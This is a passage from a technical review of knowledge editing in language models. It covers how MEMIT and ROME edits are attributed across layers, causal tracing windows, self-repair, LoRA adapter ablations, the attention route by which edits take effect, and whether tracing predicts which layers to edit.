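All three measures assume that a layer's weight change stays the same regardless of which other layers are edited. But MEMIT recalculates the gap after every layer. Suppose each layer's share reaches layer 8 unchanged. Removing layer 4's change from a finished edit then leaves a fifth of the gap open. Rerunning MEMIT on layers 5 to 8 instead closes the gap completely, because each layer now supplies a quarter. Layer 4 therefore contributes a fifth of the edit by the first procedure and nothing by the second.

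Liu and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3 8B illustrate the difference. Editing only layer 8 closed 45% of the gap. In the five-layer edit, the change at layer 8 was only about a third as long as the original gap, so applying that saved change alone could close about a third at most. Re-applying saved changes shows what each part of an existing edit does, but rerunning the edit is more useful for deciding which layers to edit.

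### A subset experiment on MEMIT

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Atul Anand (2026) used MEMIT to make 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B in batches of 100 and saved the total weight change at each of the five edited layers. Anand then reloaded the unedited model and added one, four or all five of the saved changes.

The outcome concerns facts that the edits did not touch. For each of 174 such facts, the model receives a question together with a passage that asserts a wrong answer. The measure compares two answers:

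M = log P(the passage's answer) − log P(the answer the model gave without a passage)

M is high when the model relies on the document and low when it relies on what it learned in training. In the unedited model, M varies widely from fact to fact. Anand divided the standard deviation of M after editing by the standard deviation before. A ratio of 1 means that the spread is unchanged, and a ratio below 1 means that M varies less from fact to fact after editing.

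| Weight changes applied | Ratio | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer | 0.97 to 1.03 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| Any four layers | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| All five layers | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The five single-layer reductions add up to about 0.03, less than a tenth of the joint effect. Removing one layer from the full edit undoes between 0.17 and 0.23 of the reduction, so the five removal scores add up to roughly 1, more than twice the joint effect. Neither measure is therefore a sensible way to divide the joint effect among the layers.

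The average Shapley value must be 0.38/5, or about 0.08. If we add the layers in random order, the first contributes less than 0.01 on average and the last about 0.2, which leaves about 0.17 for the middle three together. Finding each layer's Shapley value would also require measuring the ten pairs and ten triples of layers.

The layers do very little separately and a lot together, which is closer to an AND gate than to an OR gate. Four layers still produce about half of the effect, so it is not a pure AND gate. The S-shaped probability curve cannot explain this pattern, because M is a difference of log-probabilities. Anand concludes that one has to analyze the layers of the update together, and points out that a layer-by-layer analysis would have found nothing.

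The effect may grow steeply with the total size of the change, so it doesn't follow that each layer does a distinct job that the others need. If the effect grew with the cube of the number of layers, one layer would leave a ratio of 0.997 and four would leave 0.81, which is close to what Anand measured. An easy check would be to apply all five changes at a fifth of their strength, and then at four fifths. If the ratios matched those for one layer and four layers, the layers would be more or less interchangeable. Size cannot be the only thing that matters, though, because the ratio was 0.98 when Anand replaced MEMIT's changes with random ones of the same size in the same layers.

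The choice of statistic may also contribute, because standard deviations do not generally add even when the underlying changes do. The same experiment yields a value of M for each fact and subset, so one could test whether the changes in M add up for each fact.

The reduced spread is a side effect of the edit and could behave differently from the probability of the target answer. I expect the last edited layer to contribute much more to that probability by itself, since its change reaches the end of the edited range without passing through any later edited layer. But the side effect still matters. When Anand gave the edited model retrieved documents, some of them misleading, its accuracy was 45%, down from 59% before editing. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 62.75% to 60.5%. Someone who checked each of MEMIT's five layer changes separately for harm would have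 judged them all acceptable.

### Windows in causal tracing

Causal tracing has the same problem. In the appendix to the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues report that restoring the output of a single MLP module had "generally negligible effects", so they restored ten neighbouring modules at a time. The effect of 6.6 percentage points for MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL comes from restoring one such window, centred on layer 17, and we can infer little from it about layer 17 alone.

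The 8.7 points come from restoring only the hidden state after layer 15. A hidden state is a running sum, so restoring it brings back everything that earlier modules added at that token. The scores of neighbouring hidden states therefore overlap heavily, and adding them would count the same module outputs many times.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the effects of restoring single layers add up to the effect of restoring a window of layers. They restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, first one layer at a time and then in windows of three, five and ten layers. With random noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, the peak effect of a window was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed single-layer effects, respectively. They suggest that restoring several modules together may block corrupted information that would otherwise flow from one to the next, or that the modules may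 jointly perform a step that none can perform alone.

Measuring effects as changes in probability probably explains part of the excess. In the ROME experiment, the best window of ten modules raised the average probability of the correct answer from 8.5% to 15.0%. If each module had added a tenth of that rise in log-odds, the joint effect on probability would still have been about 1.3 times the sum of the separate effects. However, the scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across all their settings, some of which used logit difference.

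They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) took this approach. Single-layer changes had only marginal effects, so the researchers switched to two-by-two blocks and avoided larger ones, which might inflate the result. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how models read values from bar charts, takes a larger window effect to mean that partial recoveries build up across the layers, without concluding that all of these layers do the same job. Some layers in an effective window might reduce its effect.

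### When later layers compensate

Removing a component can also give a misleading score because later layers can partly compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on CounterFact prompts and replaced one attention layer's output with its output from a different prompt. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer's logit. Some late MLP modules, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. These changes made up for about 70% of the loss at the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, so a removal score there would be only about 30% of the layer's direct contribution.

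Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is what the head's output adds to the logit, not counting its influence on later components. If a head adds 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but its size varied greatly between heads and between tokens. Sometimes later components overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the logit. A fixed correction, such as multiplying every removal score by three, would therefore not work.

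Possibly 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so dividing by a smaller number makes the other components' contributions larger. The division also limits how exactly contributions can add up in log-odds, since anything that lengthens the residual stream shrinks the other contributions.

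It is unclear how much self-repair affects the removal scores of edits. Both studies removed parts of the trained model, whereas removing an edit restores a layer's original weights, which the later layers were trained to work with, so there may be nothing to repair. Later layers may also partly counteract the edit itself, in which case a change applied alone would look weaker than it is. One could find out by repeating Rushing and Nanda's measurement on an edited model, comparing each update's direct effect on the logit of "baseball" with the total change in that logit when the update is removed.

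### Fine-tuning adapters

The same questions arise when researchers fine-tune a model with LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds an adapter, the product of two much thinner matrices, to each chosen weight matrix. At rank one, the thin matrices are vectors, and the adapter has the same form as MEMIT's weight change for a single fact.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-one adapters in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. The adapters produced 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three tests. The team then removed the adapters one layer at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The changes were largest for layers 44, 45, 46 and 62. This measure is never negative, so it cannot show whether a layer's adapters help or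 harm.

Removing a whole type of adapter gave clearer evidence of interaction. The model still did better than the original without the attention adapters, but without the MLP adapters it did worse than the original on one of the three tests. The attention adapters were therefore harmful by themselves on that test, even though they improved the model when combined with the MLP adapters they were trained alongside.

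*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) systematically compares the "alone" and "removed" measures in a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned with LoRA to rank search results. The fine-tuned model's ranking score was 0.911, and the original model's was 0.199. The researchers kept or removed the attention updates of individual heads, single layers and windows of layers. Layers 10 to 18 and layer 29 were important by both measures. Some other updates helped when kept but made little difference when removed, which the researchers interpret as redundancy.

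Keeping the attention updates in a six-layer window within layers 10 to 18 raised the score by over 0.4, more than half of the total improvement. But the team kept all the MLP updates in place and measured this rise from the original model, which has no MLP updates. The 0.4 therefore includes the effect of the MLP updates alone. A better baseline would be the model with only its MLP updates. Measuring from the original model would also make every layer look useful by itself, and the gains from keeping single layers were nearly uniform. Some of the apparent redundancy may come from this choice of baseline.

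Contributions can also come close to adding up. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tested an adapter on 60 text-based games, keeping its updates in only one third of the layers at a time. The model's score on a rule labelled A was 0.90 with the full adapter, and 0.00, 0.52 and 0.48 with only the early, middle and late updates, respectively. The three partial scores add up to 1.00, and with so few games, the difference from 0.90 could easily be chance. The win rates were 0.90 with the full adapter, and 0.48, 0.83 and 0.50 with the early, middle and late updates. The partial rates add up to about twice the full rate, but each includes games that the model would have won without any adapter, so one would have to subtract that baseline before adding them.

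The size of an update is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *Frames2LoRA* (2026), which generates adapters from videos, some early layers received relatively large updates, yet removing those updates one at a time barely changed the score. The updates may be useless, or other layers may compensate for their removal. Applying each update alone, or removing several at once, would help distinguish these possibilities.

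## Which later components turn the edit into the new answer?

MEMIT changes the hidden state of "Jordan", but the model computes its answer from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, "of". Only attention modules move information between tokens, so the change must pass through attention to affect the answer. Attention might copy information that already favours "baseball", or a signal that a later MLP module turns into "baseball". Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing edited models with the originals, module by module.

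### Direct and indirect effects

McGrath and colleagues distinguish the direct effect of changing a module's output, which travels only along the residual stream, from the indirect effect, which comes from later modules responding to the change.

An edited layer acts directly if its own output pushes the last token's residual stream towards "baseball", and indirectly if it changes what later modules write there. In the Michael Jordan prompt, the change at "Jordan" can't have a direct effect, because each token has its own residual stream. The edited weights also process the last token, "of", but it has a different key, and MEMIT's formula is designed to preserve the outputs for other keys. So nearly all of the effect must be indirect.

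Ordinary facts seem to take a similar route. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, call neurons that raise the answer directly "value neurons" and neurons that activate those "query neurons". In GPT2-large and Llama-7B, the important value neurons were all in deep layers. MLP neurons in shallow to medium layers mainly activated attention neurons in medium to deep layers, which in turn mainly activated the deep MLP neurons. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) likewise concludes that early MLP modules add attributes to the subject's hidden state, and attention later extracts the right one. If edited facts take the same route, the layers MEMIT edits act as query neurons.

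### Scoring modules by log-probability

A model turns its final hidden state into probabilities by normalising it and multiplying it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Researchers can do the same with a hidden state from the middle of the model, as if the model ended there. Yu and Ananiadou's score compares the result before and after adding a module's output:

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

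Here h is the last token's hidden state just before the module, c is the module's output and y is the answer being scored. To study an edit, one computes the score in both models and subtracts:

ΔC(y) = C_edited(y) − C_unedited(y)

Suppose the attention module in layer 25 raises the log-probability of "baseball" from −9 to −7.5 in the unedited model, and from −9 to −3.5 in the edited one. It scores 1.5 and 5.5, so the difference, ΔC, is 4.

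The ΔC scores of all modules sum exactly to the total change in the answer's log-probability, because each module starts from the hidden state that the previous one left and the intermediate terms cancel. But a module's score then depends on what came before it. Suppose a late MLP module adds 2 to the logit of "baseball" in both the unedited and edited models. If "baseball" stood at 0.7% in the unedited model, its log-probability rises by 1.96. If attention has already brought it to 95% in the edited model, its log-probability rises by only 0.04. The module gets a ΔC of about −1.9, which wrongly suggests that the edit made it lower the probability of "baseball", although it adds the same amount to the logit in both models.

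The log-probability score still has an advantage over raw probability. Yu and Ananiadou tested several scores by deleting the ten MLP neurons each ranked highest. In Llama-7B, deleting the neurons ranked highest by log-probability lowered the correct answer's probability from 21.5% to 9.2%, slightly below the 10.0% reached by deleting those ranked highest by probability. The probability score is barely sensitive to changes in an improbable answer, and its top neurons were all in layers 23 to 31, whereas those for log-probability also included some from layer 17 onwards.

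### Four editing methods

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) applied this scoring to GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. They compared ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one MLP module, and in-context editing. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact and 16 demonstrations in the prompt. For each method, they averaged the scores over about 50 successful and 50 failed edits, using only facts that the unedited model knew.

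Attention modules in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the target answer's rise with all four methods in both models. MLP modules contributed very little in GPT2-XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. In the middle layers, attention and MLP modules together lowered the original answer.

At least for ROME and MEMIT, some attention module had to be involved. The finding is still informative because MLP modules at the last token could have been mostly responsible for turning the signal into "baseball", but apparently were not. The result for in-context editing suggests that the pattern is not limited to edited weights. Attention may be how these models retrieve an answer from earlier tokens, regardless of where the answer came from.

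The team compared successful and failed MEMIT edits to isolate what changes when an edit works. The scores must differ somewhat, because they sum to the change in log-probability, which is larger when an edit succeeds. It's also unclear where the failures begin, because MEMIT stores a smaller fraction of the requested change for some facts than for others, and a weak change at "Jordan" would leave attention with little to pass on. The comparison is probably more reliable in GPT2-XL, where MEMIT succeeded on 81% of the team's 120 test edits, than in LLaMA2-7B, where it succeeded on practically all of them, leaving few failures to compare.

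### Steering as a test

Cao and colleagues used the finding to design a steering method, MEGA. It collects last-token activations from prompts that call for the old answer and from prompts that call for the new one, then learns a linear map from the first set to the second. When a prompt resembles the edited one, MEGA applies the map in a chosen range of layers, leaving the weights unchanged. On the 120 CounterFact edits to GPT2-XL, it reached 99% efficacy, 93% generalization and 87% specificity, compared with 81%, 45% and 99% for MEMIT.

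Steering different outputs in different ranges of GPT2-XL's 48 layers is more useful for locating the effect. The table shows efficacy as a percentage.

| Steered layers | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream after attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 20–36 | 85.8 | 2.5 | 98.3 |
| 31–47 | 22.5 | 1.7 | 100.0 |
| 0–25 | 18.3 | 0.8 | 21.7 |
| 15–40 | 98.3 | 3.3 | 99.2 |
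| 22–47 | 89.2 | 4.2 | 99.2 |

The attention column agrees well with the attribution scores, because steering works best when it includes the layers from about 20 to 36. The last column is weaker evidence about attention, since the residual stream also contains the output of all earlier modules. Steering the attention output of layer 20, 25 or 30 alone gave an efficacy of only 0.8%, so here too a group of layers has a much larger effect than the layers' separate effects would suggest.

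However, the experiment steers an unedited model. It shows that mid-to-late attention can be used to install a new answer, but not that a MEMIT edit takes effect there. MLP modules can also control the answer despite the low scores for their outputs, since MEMIT changes the answer by editing these modules. It does so earlier, at the subject's last token.

MEGA did less well on Popular, a set of edits that tests whether implied facts change too. Its average score in LLaMA2-7B was 0.42, below MEMIT's 0.48.

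### Concentrated and spread edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, compared ROME's single-layer edit with MEMIT's multi-layer edit. They projected each module's output onto the vocabulary to measure how much the module contributed to the answer's logit, averaged over 1,000 facts.

In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the new answer after a ROME edit, 35 times the 0.13 it contributed to the original answer before editing. Attention contributions also rose sharply in later layers. After MEMIT edits, the contribution of each of the five edited layers, 13 to 17, increased much less, but attention around layers 25 to 35 again contributed far more than in the unedited model. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, MEMIT's edits to layers 4 to 8 barely changed the MLP contributions. Attention contributions rose instead in layers 17 to 22, close to the layers where they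 rose after ROME edits.

The two methods put very different amounts into each layer but end with a similar effect on attention. The LLaMA result also shows that a projection can be misleading for an edited layer. Layers 4 to 8 were the only layers whose weights had changed, yet they seemed to do almost nothing when measured by what they wrote towards the answer.

The GPT-2 XL measurements are more trustworthy than the LLaMA-3.2 measurements. After MEMIT edits, the new answer had a mean probability of 61% in GPT-2 XL but only about 0.01% in LLaMA-3.2. A successful edit should produce a much higher probability, so the LLaMA measurements may be for a token that the model rarely outputs, such as the answer without its leading space.

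### A mask that brings back the original answer

Holmov and colleagues then looked for weights that edits to different facts have in common. They trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each weight in an edited matrix, to work for all the training edits. The training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, deleted at most 10% of the weights and kept the model's output close to that of the unedited model.

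For MEMIT, the team made 1,000 edits in one batch, trained the mask on only the last edited layer, and tested it on a batch of 1,000 different edits. The table shows how often the model preferred the original answer.

| Model | Weights deleted from the layer | Edited model, no mask | Mask, training edits | Mask, new edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 7.2% | 82% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 0.2% | 87% | 78% |
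| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 0.0% | 88% | 70% |

In GPT-2 XL, the masked model's most probable output also matched the unedited model's on 78% of the new edits. The edits therefore hid the original answers without erasing them, though this result doesn't show where the model stores them. It makes sense that a mask on one of five edited layers can restore the original answers, because under even spreading the last layer closes a large part of the gap.

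The team concludes that edits work by "hijacking attention" because the extra attention contributions disappeared when they applied the mask. But the mask deletes weights in an MLP module that comes before those attention modules. Weakening the signal there would shrink every later response to it, whether or not that response helped produce the new answer.

It is also unclear whether the mask removes the edit itself. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the changes at the deleted positions were on average a tenth as large as the changes across the whole matrix, so the mask mostly deletes weights that the edit hardly changed. The mask may instead disable something that edits rely on. Deleting the 30% of weights that had changed most reversed over 90% of the edits. This deletes more weights than the mask does, but the result is easier to interpret.

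In a further test, the team made new ROME edits with the mask in place, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They call the masked weights necessary, but more than a third of the edits still worked without them. Testing a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop came from general damage to the layer.

### More attention or different content?

An attention module's output depends on the attention weights, which set how much "of" draws from each earlier token, and on the values, which are the information it draws. Holmov and colleagues call the later effect "overattention", but the module could contribute more to "baseball" either because "of" attends more to "Jordan" or because it attends to "Jordan" as much as before and the value there now carries "baseball".

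Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, studied the side effects of edits. For example, a model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in New York might also give "New York" as the tower's colour. In GPT-J edited with ROME, they restored the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one kind of test prompt and by 90% on another, so changed attention weights cause much of this damage.

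Extra attention to the subject is less important for the edit itself. The team added a penalty to the search for the target vector, which applied whenever a head attended more to the subject than any head in that layer had before the edit. With the penalty, ROME's efficacy on GPT-J fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, and its generalization from 99.6% to 96.4%. The mean probability of the new answer on paraphrases fell much further, from 77% to 54%. In another experiment, with 100 edits, the team stopped the search from optimising the attention weights, and about half of the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%. The weights could still shift as a by-product, so this isn't a strict test. But changing the content that heads read from the subject seems to be enough for many edits, and extra attention seems to make them stronger and less selective.

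Late attention can also work against an edit. Prompts that mention the original answer first often make an edited model return to it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) used such prompts in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, then switched off the late attention heads that pointed most strongly to the original answer. In Qwen2.5 7B edited with MEMIT, this lowered the original answer's probability from 58% to 32% and raised the new answer's from 12% to 26%. Late attention thus seems to pass on whichever answer the earlier tokens support.

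### What an intervention would have to show

The attribution scores measure what modules write during a run, without intervening on the model. They also miss indirect effects. If an attention module activates a late MLP module that then writes "baseball", the scores credit the MLP module for that part. McGrath and colleagues found that such projections correlated poorly with the effect of replacing a layer's output, except in the late layers. A high score therefore does not reliably predict what would happen if the module's contribution were removed.

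Another limitation is that GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B are old and small, and newer models may use other routes. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention modules contribute more than MLP modules to recall at the subject's last token. Holmov and colleagues tested their mask on a Qwen model but analyzed individual modules only in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2.

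Friedman and Song (2026) report a partial intervention in *Circuit-Diff*. They compared Gemma-2-2B before and after MEMIT edits using a transcoder, a network trained to express a model's MLP outputs as a sparse set of more interpretable features. When they edited the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, new features appeared at the subject's last token in layers 7 to 10, within the edited range, and at the prompt's last token in late layers. One of these features activated on phrases like "in Rome, Italy".

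They then inserted the new features into the unedited model. Across 24 edits, the top 5% of these features raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average logit, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen by their influence on the answer. Suppressing the features that had disappeared lowered the old answer's logit about as much as suppressing features chosen by influence. These figures overstate the features' natural effect, because the team could amplify the features up to eightfold and reported the best setting for each set. The transcoder also fits the edited model less well on edited prompts. Because it represents only MLP modules, the method can't test the role of attention heads.

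A direct test would exchange module outputs between the edited and unedited models. Wang and colleagues did this for side effects, using prompts that state the edited fact and then ask about another subject. Copying six layers of MLP outputs from the edited GPT-J into the unedited one lowered the correct answer's probability by up to 4.59 percentage points, and copying attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74. Together, these drops exceed the 5.26-point drop from the whole edit, most likely because the MLP and attention outputs are successive steps on the same path.

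To test this account on the edit, the experimenter should restore only the mid-to-late attention outputs at "of" to their unedited versions. If the account is right, "baseball" should then lose most of its probability, and restoring the same number of early attention outputs or of MLP outputs at "of" should have much less effect. Restoring every attention output at "of" would not test the account, because it would keep information from "Jordan" from reaching "of" whatever the later modules do.

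The reverse test would copy the mid-to-late attention outputs into the unedited model while holding the later MLP outputs fixed. If the model then answers "baseball", attention can supply the answer directly. If it answers "baseball" only when the MLP outputs are allowed to change, the MLPs contribute part of the effect that the attribution scores assign to attention.

Overattention needs a separate test, in which the edited model runs with the unedited model's attention weights but keeps its own values. The edit should fail if it depends on "of" attending more to "Jordan", and still work if the new content is enough. Failed edits would also be informative if the experimenter first measured the remaining gap at "Jordan". If that gap is as small as in successful edits, the failure must come from how the later modules process the change.

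## Does locating a fact tell us which layers to edit?

Researchers who edit models mostly choose layers by causal tracing, which measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns when they restore parts of a corrupted run. This assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model recalls it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption on individual facts and found that tracing results hardly predicted how well an edit would work. Tracing may still help find layers that work well on average, but trying edits at different layers works better.

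### Why researchers trace first

Meng and colleagues thought the MLP modules identified by tracing were the memories from which the model recalls a fact. On this view, editing a fact means overwriting the memory that holds it, so one should find that memory first.

They also measured how well edits worked at different layers, but they averaged both the editing and tracing results over many facts. Such averages can agree even if individual facts don't follow the pattern. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and for many of them the largest effect was outside the layers that MEMIT edits, which are layers 4 to 9 in the paper's numbering from 1. The effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others. If an edit works best where tracing locates the fact, ROME should do worse on these facts at layer 6, the layer it usually edits.

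### Testing the assumption fact by fact

The 652 facts came from a tenth of CounterFact, after the team had removed those that GPT-J did not complete correctly. They edited each fact at nine different layers of the 28-layer model. Their main outcome, the rewrite score, is the rise in the target answer's probability divided by the largest rise that was possible:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

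where P is the probability of the target answer. For the tracing effect, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and calculated what fraction of the lost probability returned.

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and ROME's rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In regressions predicting the rewrite score, the edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

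These figures are less striking than they look. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from edits to the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. The other methods left more variation to explain. With MEMIT, the edited layer explained only 67.7% of the variation, yet tracing added 0.1 percentage points. For ROME's scores on paraphrases, the layer explained 27.9% and tracing added 2.4 points. This larger gain doesn't show that tracing helps, because a negative relationship also adds explained variance. When the team averaged the scores for the edited prompt, paraphrases and unrelated facts, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

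Another possible objection is that a one-layer edit might miss part of what tracing locates, because tracing restores five layers at a time. The team therefore compared one-layer edits with edits that used MEMIT and fine-tuning to change exactly the five layers tracing had restored. The table gives the percentage of variation explained, for ordinary edits and for a variant called Fact Forcing.

| Method | Ordinary edit: layer alone | Added by tracing | Fact Forcing: layer alone | Added by tracing |
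|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, one layer | 94.7 | 0.1 | 42.2 | 0.3 |
| MEMIT, five layers | 67.7 | 0.1 | 34.5 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6 | 0.2 | 69.7 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5 | 0.2 | 63.4 | 3.2 |

Editing all five layers made no difference to the ordinary edits. Looking only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers did not help either, although the choice of layer should matter most for these facts. For ROME, tracing added 0.2 points on them.

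### Fact Forcing

An ordinary edit uses a clean prompt and raises the probability of a false answer, whereas tracing uses a prompt with a noisy subject and measures the probability of the correct answer. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of editing that remove some of these differences. One makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy, one makes the correct answer less likely, and one makes it more likely. The fourth, Fact Forcing, removes the most differences. It adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and then edits the weights so that the model gives the correct answer anyway. For example, the model has to complete a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is with "Spain", even though noise has obscured the university's name.

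Tracing added the most, 3.2 points, in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, and no more than 1.5 points in any other variant. The team attributes the larger gain to the noisy input, because raising the correct answer's probability on a clean prompt did not produce the same agreement. This makes sense, since with a noisy input the edit has to supply information that the noise destroyed, as restoring a clean output does. On a clean prompt, the information is already there and the edit has to override it.

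The agreement is still weak. In the five-layer experiment, the choice of layer left 36.6% of the variation unexplained, and tracing explained about an eleventh of that remainder. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

The main result held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE questions, and when the team located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. They conclude that tracing shows where hidden states carry information about an answer, but doesn't show where to intervene to change it. Both models are old, and the larger has 6 billion parameters, so later work on newer models is important for judging how far the conclusion extends.

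### One layer for every fact

If tracing cannot pick the best layer for each fact, an editor could use the same layer for all of them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* measures how much worse this is than using the best layer for each fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra edited each fact at every layer in turn, using a variant of ROME. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that was best on average, which they call a golden layer. The table gives efficacy as a percentage on four of their five datasets, with the best layer per fact first.

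| Model | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiRecent | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 99.7 / 98.9 | 89.0 / 82.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 96.9 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 100.0 / 99.1 |
| Gemma3 12B | 100.0 / 97.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 97.9 | 93.0 / 85.4 |

The first number in each pair comes from trying every layer and keeping the best result, so a method that predicts the best layer in advance can at most equal it. Except on WikiBio, which has longer target texts, perfect prediction would add less than 2.5 points. But the comparison covers only efficacy, which is already close to its maximum. Choosing a layer for each fact might help more with paraphrases, where the best fixed layer in GPT-2 XL reached only 80.3% on CounterFact.

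In practice, an editor has to choose the layer before seeing the test facts. The team chose it on a tenth of each dataset and tested it on the rest, with little loss. On CounterFact, this procedure selected layer 8 of Gemma3, which scored 99.4% on the test facts, while the best layer, 35, scored 100%. So the exact number of a golden layer can mean very little, because layers far apart may work almost equally well.

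Layers chosen on one dataset also worked on others, with an average loss of 1.8 points, but some cases were much worse. For example, a layer of Gemma3 chosen on CounterFact gave 68.1% efficacy on WikiBio, compared with 85.2% for a layer chosen on WikiBio.

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also estimate the golden layer from gradients, without making any edits. For each layer, they calculate how its weights would have to change to affect the model's loss on the original answer (g_old) and on the target answer (g_new). They then choose the layer with the highest score:

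score = Σ g_old · g_new

The sum runs over the sample facts. A layer scores highly if both gradients are large and point in similar directions. Scoring layers this way was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

The paper justifies the score by showing that a high value guarantees a small weight change is enough. To first order, the smallest change that lowers the target answer's loss by an amount d has length d/‖g_new‖. A high score means g_new cannot be short, which puts an upper limit on that length. But if small changes were the aim, one could choose the layer with the largest ‖g_new‖ and ignore the original answer. The team tested such a version on WikiBio. It gave identical results to the full method on LLaMA2 and Gemma3 but much lower efficacy on GPT-2 XL (40.6% against 74.8%), so only the GPT-2 XL result in that test supports including the original answer.

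Each of these edits changed only one layer. A good set of layers for MEMIT need not be the layers that work best individually, since editing neighbouring layers might have much the same effect.

### Does tracing find a good layer on average?

The regressions by Hase and colleagues compare different facts edited at the same layer. The layer variable absorbs any relationship between a layer's average tracing effect and its average editing success, so the regressions do not show whether locating a fact tells us which layers to edit. An invented example with two facts illustrates the problem.

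| | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Edit success, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 20 | Edit success, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Fact B | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

Tracing identifies the better layer to edit for both facts here. But at each layer, the fact with the larger tracing effect is harder to edit. The layer alone explains 98% of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing effect explains only 2 percentage points more, and a larger effect predicts less success. Also subtracting each fact's average from its scores could avoid this problem.

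In the real data from GPT-J, tracing by itself explained between 1.6% and 6.2% of the variation in ordinary edits, compared with 56% in this example. But large differences between facts could hide a relationship between the layers' averages.

Datta and colleagues directly compared ways of choosing a fixed layer. The table shows their results on zsRE as the average of four scores: efficacy, generalization, specificity and portability. Portability measures whether the edit carries over to questions that require a further step of reasoning.

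| Model | Random layers | Tracing | Gradients | Trying every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 72.4 | 78.9 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 83.1 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemma3 12B | 70.9 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 82.6 |

Tracing beat random choice on all three models. The random figure averages only three layers per model, so one very bad layer could account for much of the difference. But the results suggest that tracing can help an editor avoid poor layers, even though it helps little with individual facts. Gradients did slightly better than tracing on zsRE, though not in every other test, and trying every layer on a sample of facts worked best.

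Park and Jo (2026) compared tracing with editing across whole models in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Masked diffusion models fill in masked tokens in any order instead of predicting the next one. They moved a window of four edited layers through each model and correlated the edits' average efficacy with the average tracing effect. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so an unreliable tracing result is unlikely to explain the difference. In Dream, edits kept working in later layers, where tracing effects had fallen.

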